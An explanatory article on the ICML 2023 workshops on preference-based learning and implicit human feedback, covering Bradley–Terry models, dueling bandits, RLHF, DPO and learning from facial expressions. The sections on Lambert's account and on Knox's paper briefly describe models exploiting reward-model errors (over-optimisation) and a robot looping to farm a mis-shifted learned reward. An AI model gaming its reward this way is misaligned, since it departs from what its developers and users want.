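# The ICML 2023 workshops on preference-based learning and implicit human feedback

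## Learning from human feedback before July 2023

On 28 and 29 July 2023, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main annual meetings, hosted two workshops in Honolulu on how machines learn from people. "The Many Facets of Preference-Based Learning" covered learning from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two options. "Interactive Learning with Implicit Human Feedback" covered learning from unintentional signals, such as a glance, a frown or a click. ChatGPT was eight months old, and OpenAI had trained it partly on human comparisons, so methods that small research communities had developed for search engines and robots had suddenly become central to an industry. How far people's choices and reactions reveal what they want is also a central question in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

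ICML workshops are less formal than the conference they follow. ICML's 2023 call for proposals described a one-day, informal forum for new questions, with invited speakers, panels, posters and contributed papers. The preference workshop accepted papers of four to six pages and published no proceedings, according to ICML's *call for papers* (2023). The implicit feedback workshop accepted up to eight pages, and Bobu (2023), in *CfP to ICML2023 Workshop on Interactive Learning with Implicit Human Feedback*, told authors that they could still submit the same work to a conference or journal. A workshop paper is therefore often an early version of a paper better known by its later publication date.

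### Comparisons instead of scores

*Do you Prefer Learning with Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2023), a tutorial from December of that year, compared the main ways to teach a machine what a good output looks like. Demonstrations carry a lot of information but take time and money. Numerical scores are still informative but are a burden to give. Preference feedback is a person's judgement that one option is better than another, with no score attached. It is quick and easy to give, but coarse.

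The usual argument for preference-based learning is that people are more reliable when they compare than when they assign numbers, and the organisers repeated it in ICML's *The Many Facets of Preference-based Learning* (2023). Someone who has tasted two soups can say which is better, but may not know whether the first is a 6 or a 7. However, comparisons carry less information than scores. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) notes that comparisons can be worked out from scores, but not the reverse.

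To get back from comparisons to something a machine can maximise, researchers need a feedback model, an assumption about how a person's true wishes produce the feedback the machine observes. The most common one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It gives each option a hidden number, its utility u, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B))).

Two options with equal utilities each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The option with the higher utility has a 73% chance if the gap is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. Adding 10 to every utility changes none of these probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps. Chess uses the same model in another form, since an Elo rating, as Saha and Gopalan point out, estimates a player's hidden utility from wins and losses.

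People's errors in comparing options carry information about how strongly they prefer one to another. If everyone always picked the option with the higher utility, however small the gap, comparisons between single options would reveal their order but not the distances between them. A system could not then tell whether people would rather have a safe middling outcome or a gamble between the best and the worst. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this. When comparisons are error-free, or when the relation between the utility gap and the probability of choosing the better option is unknown, it can be impossible to identify the best policy (the rule by which a system chooses its actions). Under Bradley–Terry, a system can infer the distances from how often people disagree, but the distances are right only if people's errors follow the curve that model assumes.

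### The dueling bandit

The dueling bandit problem is about choosing which comparisons to make, whereas Bradley–Terry describes how one comparison comes out. The problem's name comes from the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler with a row of slot machines whose payouts are unknown must divide the pulls between trying new machines and playing the best one so far.

Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, replaced the bandit problem's numerical reward with a comparison between two options. Their application was search engines, whose builders paid people to grade results by hand. This cost money and was done without knowing who would be searching or why. An existing alternative was to mix the results of two ranking methods into one list and see which method's results the user clicked. Each search then serves as a comparison,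 or "duel", between the two methods.

*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, introduced the version with a finite list of options.

1. There are K options, for example K ranking methods.
2. In each round the system picks two of them, and it may pick the same one twice.
3. The system sees which option won and nothing else. Option b beats option c with a fixed, unknown probability of 1/2 + ε, where ε depends on the pair.
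4. This goes on for T rounds, and the aim is to keep the total regret low.

In an ordinary bandit problem, regret is the money the gambler lost by not playing the best machine throughout. A dueling bandit problem has no payouts and compares two options at a time, so Yue and colleagues measure each option by the best option's probability of beating it, minus one half. If the best option beats X 70% of the time and Y 60% of the time, these gaps are 0.2 and 0.1. A duel between X and Y then has a "strong" regret of 0.3, the sum of the gaps, and a "weak" regret of 0.1, the smaller gap. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a survey of the field by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), uses the average gap, 0.15, which is half the strong regret.

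When regret is measured by the sum or the average, every informative round adds regret, because the only round without regret is one in which the best option duels itself. Interleaved Filter, the algorithm that Yue and colleagues proposed, keeps one option as the current candidate and has it duel all the others in turn. It discards any option that is worse than the candidate with high confidence. If a challenger proves better, the challenger becomes the candidate and the counting restarts. The last option left duels itself for the remaining rounds.

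The expected regret of the better of their two variants grows in proportion to (K/ε) log T, where ε is now the gap between the two best options, and they proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Telling apart two options with gap ε takes on the order of 1/ε² duels, each adding about ε to the regret, for a total of about 1/ε per option. Because log T grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

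### When no option beats all the others

All of this assumes that the options have a single order from best to worst. The Bradley–Terry model guarantees such an order because it gives each option one number. Social choice theorists, who study rules for combining many people's preferences into one decision, have long recognised that a group's preferences may not form such an order.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. If three people rank three options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. There is no Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in head-to-head majority comparison. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would give all three options the same utility and predict 50% for every pair, when the true majority is 67%.

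In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) drew sets of ranking methods from a Microsoft web-search dataset and found that the chance that a set had a Condorcet winner fell quickly as the sets grew.

One solution is the Borda score, an option's average chance of beating the other options. It always exists, and it is easy to estimate by comparing each option with random opponents. In the cycle, all three options score 50%. But a Condorcet winner may not have the highest Borda score. If A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B always beats C, then A scores 51% and B scores 74.5%.

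It also depends on which other options are on the list. Adding an exact copy of A to the cycle gives C, which tends to beat A, a second easy opponent. C rises to 56% and B drops to 44%, although no one's preferences have changed. Dudík and colleagues considered this sensitivity to copies particularly damaging for machine learning, where a large set of candidate policies may contain many that behave identically.

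They instead proposed the von Neumann winner, a lottery over options that no single option beats more than half the time. For the cycle, the lottery draws A, B or C, each with probability one third. Against this lottery, A ties with itself, beats B two thirds of the time and beats C one third of the time, which averages to exactly one half. The same holds for B and C. Adding a copy of A splits A's one-third probability between the two copies.

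Such a lottery always exists. In a game where two players each choose an option and the winner of the duel takes a point from the loser, neither player has a built-in advantage, because the game is symmetric. John von Neumann's minimax theorem therefore guarantees a lottery over the options that at least breaks even against any opponent. Where there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery puts all its weight on it. Choosing at random is an odd way for a search engine to answer, though in the web-search data, at least, the lotteries were small. Among more than a million sampled cases, none needed more than five options, and most needed one or three. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still takes a version of the von Neumann winner as its goal.

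### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. A programmer normally writes the reward function, a rule that gives each behaviour or output a number. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead fits the reward function to human comparisons. Wang and colleagues note that dueling bandits are the special case with a single step. In general, a person may compare whole sequences of actions. Researchers had worked on RLHF for about a decade by 2023, and Christiano and colleagues applied it to deep neural networks in 2017.

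For a language model, the action is a response to a prompt, and the policy is the probability the model assigns to each possible response. The standard method in 2023 had three stages.

1. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Saha and Gopalan describe supervised training of this kind as a warm start, which cuts the number of comparisons needed later.
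2. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a number r, so that the Bradley–Terry formula with r in place of u makes the choices people made as probable as possible. The training loss for each pair is −log P(preferred response beats the other). If the reward model scores the preferred response 2 and the other 1, the loss is 0.31; with the scores swapped it is 1.31.
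3. The language model produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training maximises the average of r minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the stage-one model. The constant β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back.

The people have gone home by the third stage. From then on the reward model stands in for them, including on responses unlike any they ever saw. It also gives one number per response, whoever the labellers were, so any cycles in their preferences have vanished by the time training begins. (Direct preference optimization, on the programme of the 28 July workshop, does without a separate reward model.)

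### Feedback that nobody meant to give

Implicit feedback is information a person gives off without meaning to rate anything. In her call for papers, Bobu listed speech, eye movements, facial expressions and gestures among the sources. A labeller knows what "better" refers to and that someone will use the answer. A person who frowns isn't answering a question, and may be frowning because they are unhappy with the robot or because the sun is in their eyes.

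Such signals are attractive because they require no extra effort from the person and come from the actual user and situation, both of which a paid labeller has to imagine. But someone has to work out what the signals mean, which is hard, and much of the 29 July workshop was about this. For example, Yue and Joachims warned that people tend to click on results near the top of the page, relevant or not, so a raw count of clicks partly measures position. Mixing two rankings into one list avoids much of this problem, because both methods are then compared on the same page.

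A click on a mixed list is relevant to both workshops. "Preference" refers to the form of the feedback, which here is a comparison, and "implicit" means that the user didn't intend to make it.

### The mood of the week

RLHF was also prominent at the main conference. The preview by Smith (2023), *What's coming up at #ICML2023?*, listed a tutorial on it, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave one of the four invited talks, on proxy objectives. Because the true objective is hard to compute, engineers optimise a proxy that approximates it locally. *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023) presented RLHF as a chain of such approximations, from what users want, to what labellers prefer in a controlled setting, to what the reward model predicts. Each approximation can widen the gap between what people wanted and what they get.

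Nathan Lambert, an RLHF researcher, reported on the talk and the conference in *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. Much of his account concerns over-optimisation. As training pushes the learned reward higher, the real quality of the responses first improves and then declines, because the model begins to exploit the reward model's mistakes. OpenAI reportedly tracked this risk by measuring the model's KL distance from the starting model. Schulman's intuition was that reinforcement learning requires a larger KL distance for the same gain than the simpler method of generating several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one.

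The public studies of over-optimisation used one reward model to simulate the human judge, and Lambert doubted that these simulations matched the reward models behind GPT-4 and Claude. Better evidence was hard to get. Many companies told him off the record that clever reward functions for particular domains were driving some of their best applications, but that they could not say so publicly. This is hearsay, though it fits how little the leading companies were publishing about their training at the time.

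Lambert also saw potential in implicit feedback. When chatbot users ask for a second answer, close the tab or type something angry, their behaviour gives some information about the previous response. Recommender systems already learned from such behaviour. Lambert expected future training to combine comparisons with these signals, but he worried about stability, because a more specific reward function makes it easier for reinforcement learning to find and exploit its flaws.

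## 28 July 2023: The Many Facets of Preference-Based Learning

Four of the workshop's five organisers worked in industry: Aadirupa Saha at Apple, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and Robert Busa-Fekete at Google Research, and Branislav Kveton at Amazon's AWS AI Labs. The fifth, Viktor Bengs, was at LMU in Munich. The workshop's website listed two aims: to bring together the communities where preference-based learning had played a major role, and to connect theory to practice by identifying real systems that could benefit from preference feedback.

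In *Call for Paper*, Bengs (2023) listed 18 fields, including control theory, econometrics, fairness, robotics, search engines and social choice theory. Several of these fields use the same mathematics. For example, economists who study which of several products a shopper will buy often use the multinomial logit model. When there are only two products, it is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model.

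### Talks and papers

Two of the eight invited speakers, Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims, had introduced the dueling bandit together 14 years earlier. Yue, by then at Caltech, returned to the subject in *Dueling Bandits for Online Preference Learning* (2023). Joachims, of Cornell, gave *Learning from Pairwise Preferences* (2023), subtitled "From Search Rankings to ChatBots". Vineet Goyal of Columbia gave *MNL-Bandit* (2023), on assortment selection, the problem of learning which set of products to offer. Eytan Bakshy of Meta spoke on *Efficient Optimization with Many Objectives*.

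Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford gave a talk titled *Vignettes on Pairwise-Feedback Mechanisms for Learning with Uncertain Preferences*. Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon turned to ethics with *Eliciting Human Judgments for Moral Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Chi Jin of Princeton asked whether RLHF is harder than standard reinforcement learning, a question that is also the title of a paper he wrote with Wang and Liu.

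ICML published an abstract for only one of the eight talks, *Aligning Robots with Human Preferences*, by Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford. Sadigh planned to cover robots that choose the most informative questions to ask a person, and ways to reduce the number of questions. A large language model could also help design the reward function by supplying preferences that people find hard to specify. The last part was about how a robot that makes its own learning visible to people can lead them to give it more useful demonstrations.

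ICML's programme lists 41 papers but omits one by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that has its own page, so there were at least 42. ICML labels that paper and one by Knox and colleagues as orals, and a paper by Hou and colleagues also had a slot in the timetable.

### Direct preference optimization

The best-known paper from the workshop is about removing most of the machinery of RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the same objective as the last stage of RLHF. For each prompt x, that stage looks for the policy π that maximises the average of

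r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where π generates the responses y, and π_ref is the reference model, the one that training starts from. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

The best policy, π*, multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x) to make the probabilities add up to 1. It is the best because the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when π equals π*.

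The formula is no use for training as it stands, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round and solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Under Bradley–Terry only the difference between two rewards matters. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a person prefers one response to the other, written entirely in terms of the policy. The loss for a pair is

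−log σ( β × (log-ratio of the preferred response − log-ratio of the other) ),

where σ is the logistic function and a response's log-ratio is log(π/π_ref). Training on this loss is ordinary classification.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the preferred response and −3 for the other. The model is then about 7 times as likely as the reference model to produce the preferred response, and about one-twentieth as likely to produce the other. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, the implied probability of the human choice is 62%, and the loss is 0.474. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.693. Each pair's influence on the update is proportional to one minus the implied probability. That factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38 for this pair, and it is larger for pairs the model still gets wrong.

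Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO by having a language model write positive continuations of film reviews, which a sentiment classifier scored. Because the classifier's score was the true reward, they could measure how much reward each method obtained for a given KL distance. In 22 training runs across several methods, DPO had the best trade-off between reward and KL distance, even against reinforcement learning that used the true scores.

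In the second test, the models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time, against 57% for reinforcement learning at its best setting. Human judges who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. These leads are modest, and the models had at most about 6 billion parameters. The larger gain was convenience, since DPO doesn't generate new responses during training and needs little tuning.

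The simplicity has drawbacks, some of which come from the loss itself. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so log-ratios of −1 for the preferred response and −6 for the rejected one give the same loss as +2 and −3, even though the preferred response has become less likely in the first case. It also measures change from the reference model and ignores which response is now more likely. If the reference model made the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, either pair of shifts would still leave it almost 7 times as likely. And the loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin grows. With one label per pair, the data don't show how large the margin should be, so the model can drift much further from the reference model than the KL penalty was meant to allow.

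Researchers soon began to study how learning a preference differs from ranking responses correctly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), a talk at the following year's ICML, examined ranking accuracy, or how often a model gives the preferred response the higher probability. Ranking accuracy correlates strongly with win rate, the usual measure of success, as long as the model stays close to the reference model. The talk used this correlation to examine how DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses, differs from RLHF, which learns from responses the current model has just produced.

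DPO still became standard. A January 2025 textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models*, has a section on it and presents it as a way to avoid the difficulty of training a good reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* followed in March. Both emphasise that DPO is simpler than RLHF, and the survey adds that it is more stable. This coverage is good evidence that DPO is widely used, but weaker evidence that it produces better models than RLHF. DPO also retains the Bradley–Terry assumption, which researchers looking for a von Neumann winner were still trying to do without in 2025. It is less useful where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, because reinforcement learning can then use the result of the check as its reward.

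### What people judge when they compare

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), an oral presentation, questioned the usual feedback model, which Rafailov and colleagues accepted. It concerned tasks with many steps, such as driving a robot, in which people compare two short clips of behaviour, called segments. Most researchers assumed that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards within it.

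Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and loses one point for every step. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be split 50–50, but almost anyone would choose the segment that moves towards the goal.

Knox and colleagues instead assume that people judge by regret, meaning how much worse a segment is than the best possible behaviour. (This is not the regret of the bandit problem, which adds up over a whole run of duels.) Where actions have predictable results, a segment's regret is

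V*(start) − [ partial return + V*(end) ],

where V* is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given position. The robot starts at −5. After two steps towards the goal it is at −3, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps away it is at −7, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting the difference in regret into the logistic formula predicts that 98% of people will choose the first segment.

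The optimal advantage of a single action is the negative of its regret. It is zero for an optimal action and below zero for any other. A step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, and a step away has an advantage of −2, because the agent loses one point for the step and another for undoing it.

The standard training method fits a function whose sum over each segment best explains people's choices. Engineers call this function a reward because they assume that people add up rewards. If people add up advantages instead, the same method on the same data will learn an approximation of the optimal advantage.

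Mistaking the learned advantage for a reward is less harmful than it sounds, because it leaves the best policies unchanged if the advantage is exact. The best action in every state then scores zero and any other action scores less, so a policy can reach the highest possible total, zero, only by always taking a best action. Learning also becomes easier, since the immediate score shows which action is best. But reinforcement learning is then unnecessary, because the robot could just take the highest-scoring action in each state.

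The problem comes from errors in the learned function. Adding a constant to every step's score doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length, so comparisons alone can't determine where zero lies. Suppose the learned scores are all 1.5 too high, so that a step away from the goal earns −0.5 and a step back earns +1.5, a net gain of 1 per round trip. A robot that treats these scores as rewards will pace back and forth forever instead of finishing. If such loops lose points, it will try to finish, even in a task where it should keep going.

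Knox and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, using a program that generated preferences according to the regret model. When they shifted the learned scores so that the best action in every state scored exactly zero, treating the scores as rewards and choosing the highest-scoring action performed equally well in each of 90 worlds. Without the shift, the two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the difference was in the direction expected from the loop argument.

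They don't recommend the shift in practice because it could do harm if people do judge by partial return. Instead, they suggest adding segments that continue past the end of the task, where each step earns no reward. This moved the best scores closer to zero but didn't remove the problem.

The experiments show what happens if people judge by regret. The evidence that they do comes from an earlier study by Knox and others (2022), in which the regret model fitted a set of human preferences better than partial return did. To notice regret, a judge needs some idea of the best possible behaviour, which is easy on a small grid but much harder for a labeller comparing two long answers on an unfamiliar subject. Knox and colleagues accept that their model doesn't describe all human preferences.

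For chatbots, the regret model mainly changes how to interpret existing training. The developers of ChatGPT and similar systems trained each reply in a multi-turn conversation as if nothing came after it. Knox and colleagues find no good justification for this if the learned function is a reward, since rewards are meant to be summed over a whole task. If it is an optimal advantage, later turns need no separate treatment, because the advantage of a reply already includes its effect on them. The code is the same under both interpretations, but the difference would matter to a developer who wanted to train a model on the outcome of a whole conversation.

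### The price of learning from comparisons

A third line of work at the workshop was about guarantees. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied learning from a fixed set of comparisons, assuming the reward is a linear function of known features. They proved that the usual way of fitting the reward converges on the right answer, but that a policy trained on the fitted reward can still fail. Maximising the estimated reward favours options whose estimates are too high, often because there is little data on them. Zhu and colleagues instead used pessimism, which means scoring each option near the low end of what the data allow. This gives better policies, provided that the comparisons cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

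Wang and colleagues, whose paper shares its title with Jin's talk, let the system request more comparisons as it learns. Their "preference-to-reward interface" converts people's comparisons into numerical rewards that any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use.

1. The system records one run of random behaviour as a fixed baseline. It also keeps a set of candidate reward functions, which at first contains every function under consideration.
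2. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new run, the system checks how far the candidates disagree about the difference in reward between that run and the baseline. If they nearly agree, it returns that difference without asking anyone.
3. Otherwise it asks people to compare the run with the baseline many times and converts the share of wins into a reward, for example by solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the gap.
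4. It drops the candidates that fit the answers badly.

The algorithm needs no more practice in its environment than it would with ordinary rewards. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of questions for people is at most proportional to

d² / (α² g²).

Here d measures how complicated the set of candidate reward functions is, and g is how much error in the rewards the algorithm can tolerate. The slope α is the smallest change in the probability of winning per point of reward. The formula doesn't include the number of practice runs, so an algorithm that needs ten times as many runs doesn't need ten times as many human answers, as it would if people were asked about every run.

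Wang and colleagues conclude that using preferences adds little or no difficulty. That is fair for the amount of practice, but a small α can make the number of human answers very large. The Bradley–Terry curve is nearly flat when one option is much better than the other. An option that is better by 5 points wins 99.3% of the time, and one that is better by 6 wins 99.8%, so it takes a great many comparisons to tell these gaps apart. The factor 1/α² is about 26 if gaps never exceed 1 point, but more than 22,000 if they can reach 5.

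The bound requires a known curve with a positive slope because of the two impossibility results mentioned earlier. For error-free comparisons, the curve is a step, flat everywhere except at a gap of zero, so the size of a gap can't be inferred from the answers.

An unknown curve causes the same problem even when people do make errors. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and A to C about 90% of the time. Bradley–Terry places B 38% of the way from C to A, but another curve that fits the same three percentages could place it at 45%. An action that leads to A 40% of the time and to C otherwise is better than B under the first curve and worse under the second. More data on these three comparisons would not show which curve is correct, and two candidate curves are enough for the proof.

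Because preferences can be cyclical, Wang and colleagues drop rewards in the rest of the paper and look for a von Neumann winner among policies. They extend the two-player game behind that idea to multi-step tasks by giving each player its own copy of the environment. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy, each player's policy is a von Neumann winner.

If people judge only the final state, each player can use a standard method designed for rewards that can change unpredictably from one run to the next. After every run, a person compares the two final states, and the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser 0. If the method's total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of runs, halving the error in the answer takes four times as many runs.

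If the state is the text written so far, a chatbot's reply fits this special case, because the final state is the whole reply. However, the methods that Wang and colleagues prove to be fast need an environment with few states or a simple linear structure, and even a short question has far too many possible replies to list.

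## 29 July 2023: Interactive Learning with Implicit Human Feedback

Seven researchers organised the second workshop: Andi Peng, Akanksha Saran, Andreea Bobu, Tengyang Xie, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Anca Dragan and John Langford. In their call for papers, which Bobu circulated in April, they noted that interactive systems typically learn from labelled rewards or numerical scores. They wanted algorithms that could also work out a person's intentions from implicit feedback.

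The call listed three difficulties. A system's own choices affect the data it receives, so a robot that never enters the kitchen collects no data on how people react to it there. The environment can change quickly, which makes old feedback misleading. People also express what they want in many forms, few of which look like the reward labels or demonstrations that standard methods require.

ICML's programme lists eight invited talks, two panels and 38 papers, five of them spotlights. It gives the talks' titles without abstracts. Dorsa Sadigh, who also spoke at the preference workshop, covered interactive learning "in the era of large models". Jesse Thomason of the University of Southern California and Amazon discussed language in embodied systems, such as robots. Daniel Brown of the University of Utah spoke on pitfalls in learning rewards from human feedback, and Taylor Kessler Faulkner of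 the University of Washington on robots that learn from "real people". David Abel of DeepMind spoke on "three dogmas" of reinforcement learning. Jonathan Grizou of the University of Glasgow called internal consistency the "4th pillar" of interactive learning.

The other two talks are easier to connect to published work. Bradley Knox's talk had the same title as a 2020 paper he co-wrote on learning from facial expressions. Paul Mineiro of Microsoft Research gave "Contextual Bandits without Rewards". A contextual bandit is a bandit problem in which the system receives some information about the situation before it chooses. The closest published work is on interaction-grounded learning, a method Mineiro developed with Xie, Langford and others.

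### Reading reward from faces

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind Knox's talk, was about learning from people who did not know they were teaching. Earlier studies had asked participants to train a system with their facial expressions, which makes the expressions deliberate. Cui, Zhang and colleagues told participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

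Their method first trains a neural network to predict rewards from faces, in a task where the researchers already know the rewards. The system then uses this network to learn from a viewer's face alone.

The training task was Robotaxi, a simulated taxi on a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen people each watched three episodes of flawed driving. Their pay rose with the taxi's score, which gave them a reason to care how it did.

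Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves to find out whether faces contained enough information. They watched the recordings next to a version of the game that disguised the objects, then ranked the three object types by reward. On average they ordered about 60% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best scored 78%, the only result clearly better than chance.

The network receives head movements and facial muscle activity from a short window around each event, including some time afterwards, because reactions can lag. It outputs a probability for each of the three rewards. It receives no information about the game, so it can't simply learn that parked cars are bad. To rank the objects, the system starts by treating every ranking as equally likely and updates these probabilities after each reaction. If the viewer looks pleased whenever the taxi reaches a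 certain kind of object, rankings with that object at the top become more likely.

On episodes held back from training, the rankings were significantly better than chance. Ten new people then watched one live episode each, in which the taxi adjusted its driving to their reactions. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than a random policy would. In seven, the rewards rated most probable at the end were ones that lead to optimal driving. A random policy is easy to beat, and Cui and colleagues call this test preliminary.

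They also adapted the network to a physical robot that sorted cans into a recycling bin while fourteen of the original participants watched. They ranked eight of the robot's movements by how positive the viewers looked, and this ranking had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true order, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The ranking averaged over all the viewers, and the network had already trained on their faces.

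All the participants sat in an isolated room with their attention on the machine, whereas people at home are often busy with something else. Cui and colleagues also warned that someone could use the technique to read people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent.

### Learning what a signal means

EMPATHIC needs a training task with known rewards, but interaction-grounded learning does not. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a smart speaker whose owner has a personal way of showing pleasure or annoyance. In each round, the system sees a situation, chooses an action and receives a signal. Nobody tells the system whether the action was right or wrong, or what any signal means.

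The system has to learn a policy and a decoder together. The decoder gives each signal a score between 0 and 1 to estimate whether the action was right. Xie and colleagues maximise the difference between the policy's average decoded score and that of choosing actions at random. Maximising the decoded score alone doesn't work, because a decoder that treats every signal as praise gets a perfect score.

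This works if the signal depends only on whether the action was right. A pleased owner must make the same kinds of sound whatever the question and the answer were. Let V be the share of a policy's actions that are right, s₁ the decoder's average score after right actions, and s₀ its average after wrong ones. The policy's average decoded score is then V·s₁ + (1 − V)·s₀, and its lead over random choice is

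(V − V_random) × (s₁ − s₀).

If a decoder scores right actions higher than wrong ones on average, the policy with the largest lead is the one that is right most often.

But the lead is also positive when both factors are negative, so the system could mistake annoyance for pleasure and learn to get everything wrong. Suppose there are ten actions and one is right, so that random choice succeeds 10% of the time. A perfect policy with a perfect decoder has a lead of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A policy that is always wrong, with a reversed decoder, has a lead of (−0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. The correct interpretation has the larger lead because random actions are usually wrong. With two actions, both interpretations have a lead of 0.5 and the system can't tell them apart.

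Xie and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The system guessed what each digit was, and the signal was a picture of a 1 if the guess was right and a 0 if it was wrong. It learned to identify 82% of digits correctly, compared with 86% for a system that was told whether each guess was right.

Grouping the signals first and interpreting them later would also solve this task, but not every task. Suppose a correct guess produces a picture of a 3 and a wrong guess produces a picture of any other digit. Under random guessing, all ten digits appear equally often, so the pictures alone don't reveal which digit signals a correct guess. But a policy that always guesses correctly produces only 3s, while no policy can make any other digit appear more than about 11% of the time.

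The assumption about the signal is strong. If a person imagines a number and a machine displays its guess, a brain recording will reflect the number on the screen as well as the person's judgement of it. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) showed that the original method can fail badly in such cases. In one example, there are ten equally likely situations, each with a different right action, and the signal is the number of the chosen action, plus one if the choice was right. A system that always chooses action 1 and interprets the signal "1" as praise has a lead of 0.8, even though it is wrong 90% of the time and treats its failures as successes. The perfect policy has a lead of zero with any decoder, because its signals are spread evenly over all ten numbers, as they are under random choice.

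The 2022 method learns a separate decoder for each action, so the signal may depend on the action but still not on the situation.

1. For each action, the system looks for a way to predict the decoder's score from the situation. The prediction should match on real pairs of situation and signal but not on shuffled ones. This separates the signals into two groups, without showing which group means "right".
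2. It then uses prior knowledge about a baseline policy. If random choices of that action are right less than half the time, the rarer group must be the one that means "right".

In a simulated version of the number task, with three numbers to choose from, the original method stayed at chance (33%). The new one reached 89% with little noise in the signal and 64% at the highest noise level tested. The simulator drew on real brain scans, but nobody used the system live. In *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024) kept the original assumption and trained the decoder to satisfy it, using a measure of how much the signal still reveals about the situation and action once the reward is known. They reported better results than earlier methods.

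### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

One spotlight paper, *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, was about the information people leave in data when they decide what to record and when to stop. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied systems that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour, with a reward attached to each step. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards, and the systems often still learned to behave well.

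Two of their tasks used simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, that had to move forward without falling. The table shows the average number of steps before a run ended, out of a maximum of 1,000, after training on medium-quality records. ATAC and CQL are learning algorithms.

| Rewards used in training | Hopper, ATAC | Walker, ATAC | Walker, CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 808 | 977 | 991 |
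| All zero | 1,000 | 1,000 | 105 |
| Random | 999 | 998 | 87 |
| Sign reversed | 998 | 1,000 | 322 |
| Behaviour in the record | 457 | 840 | 840 |

With ATAC, the hopper stayed upright longer when trained on any of the wrong rewards than when trained on the true one. Staying upright isn't the whole task, but the hopper's longer recorded runs also had higher scores.

Li and colleagues trace this to a combination of pessimism and biased data. Like the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues, algorithms of this kind assume the worst about anything the record doesn't cover. The recordings stopped when the robot fell, and for the wrong-reward runs Li and colleagues also removed the step in which it fell. Falling therefore led outside the record, and a pessimistic algorithm avoided it whatever the rewards were. (Removing those steps doesn't account for the result by itself, since the hopper trained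 on true rewards lasted only 840 steps without them.)

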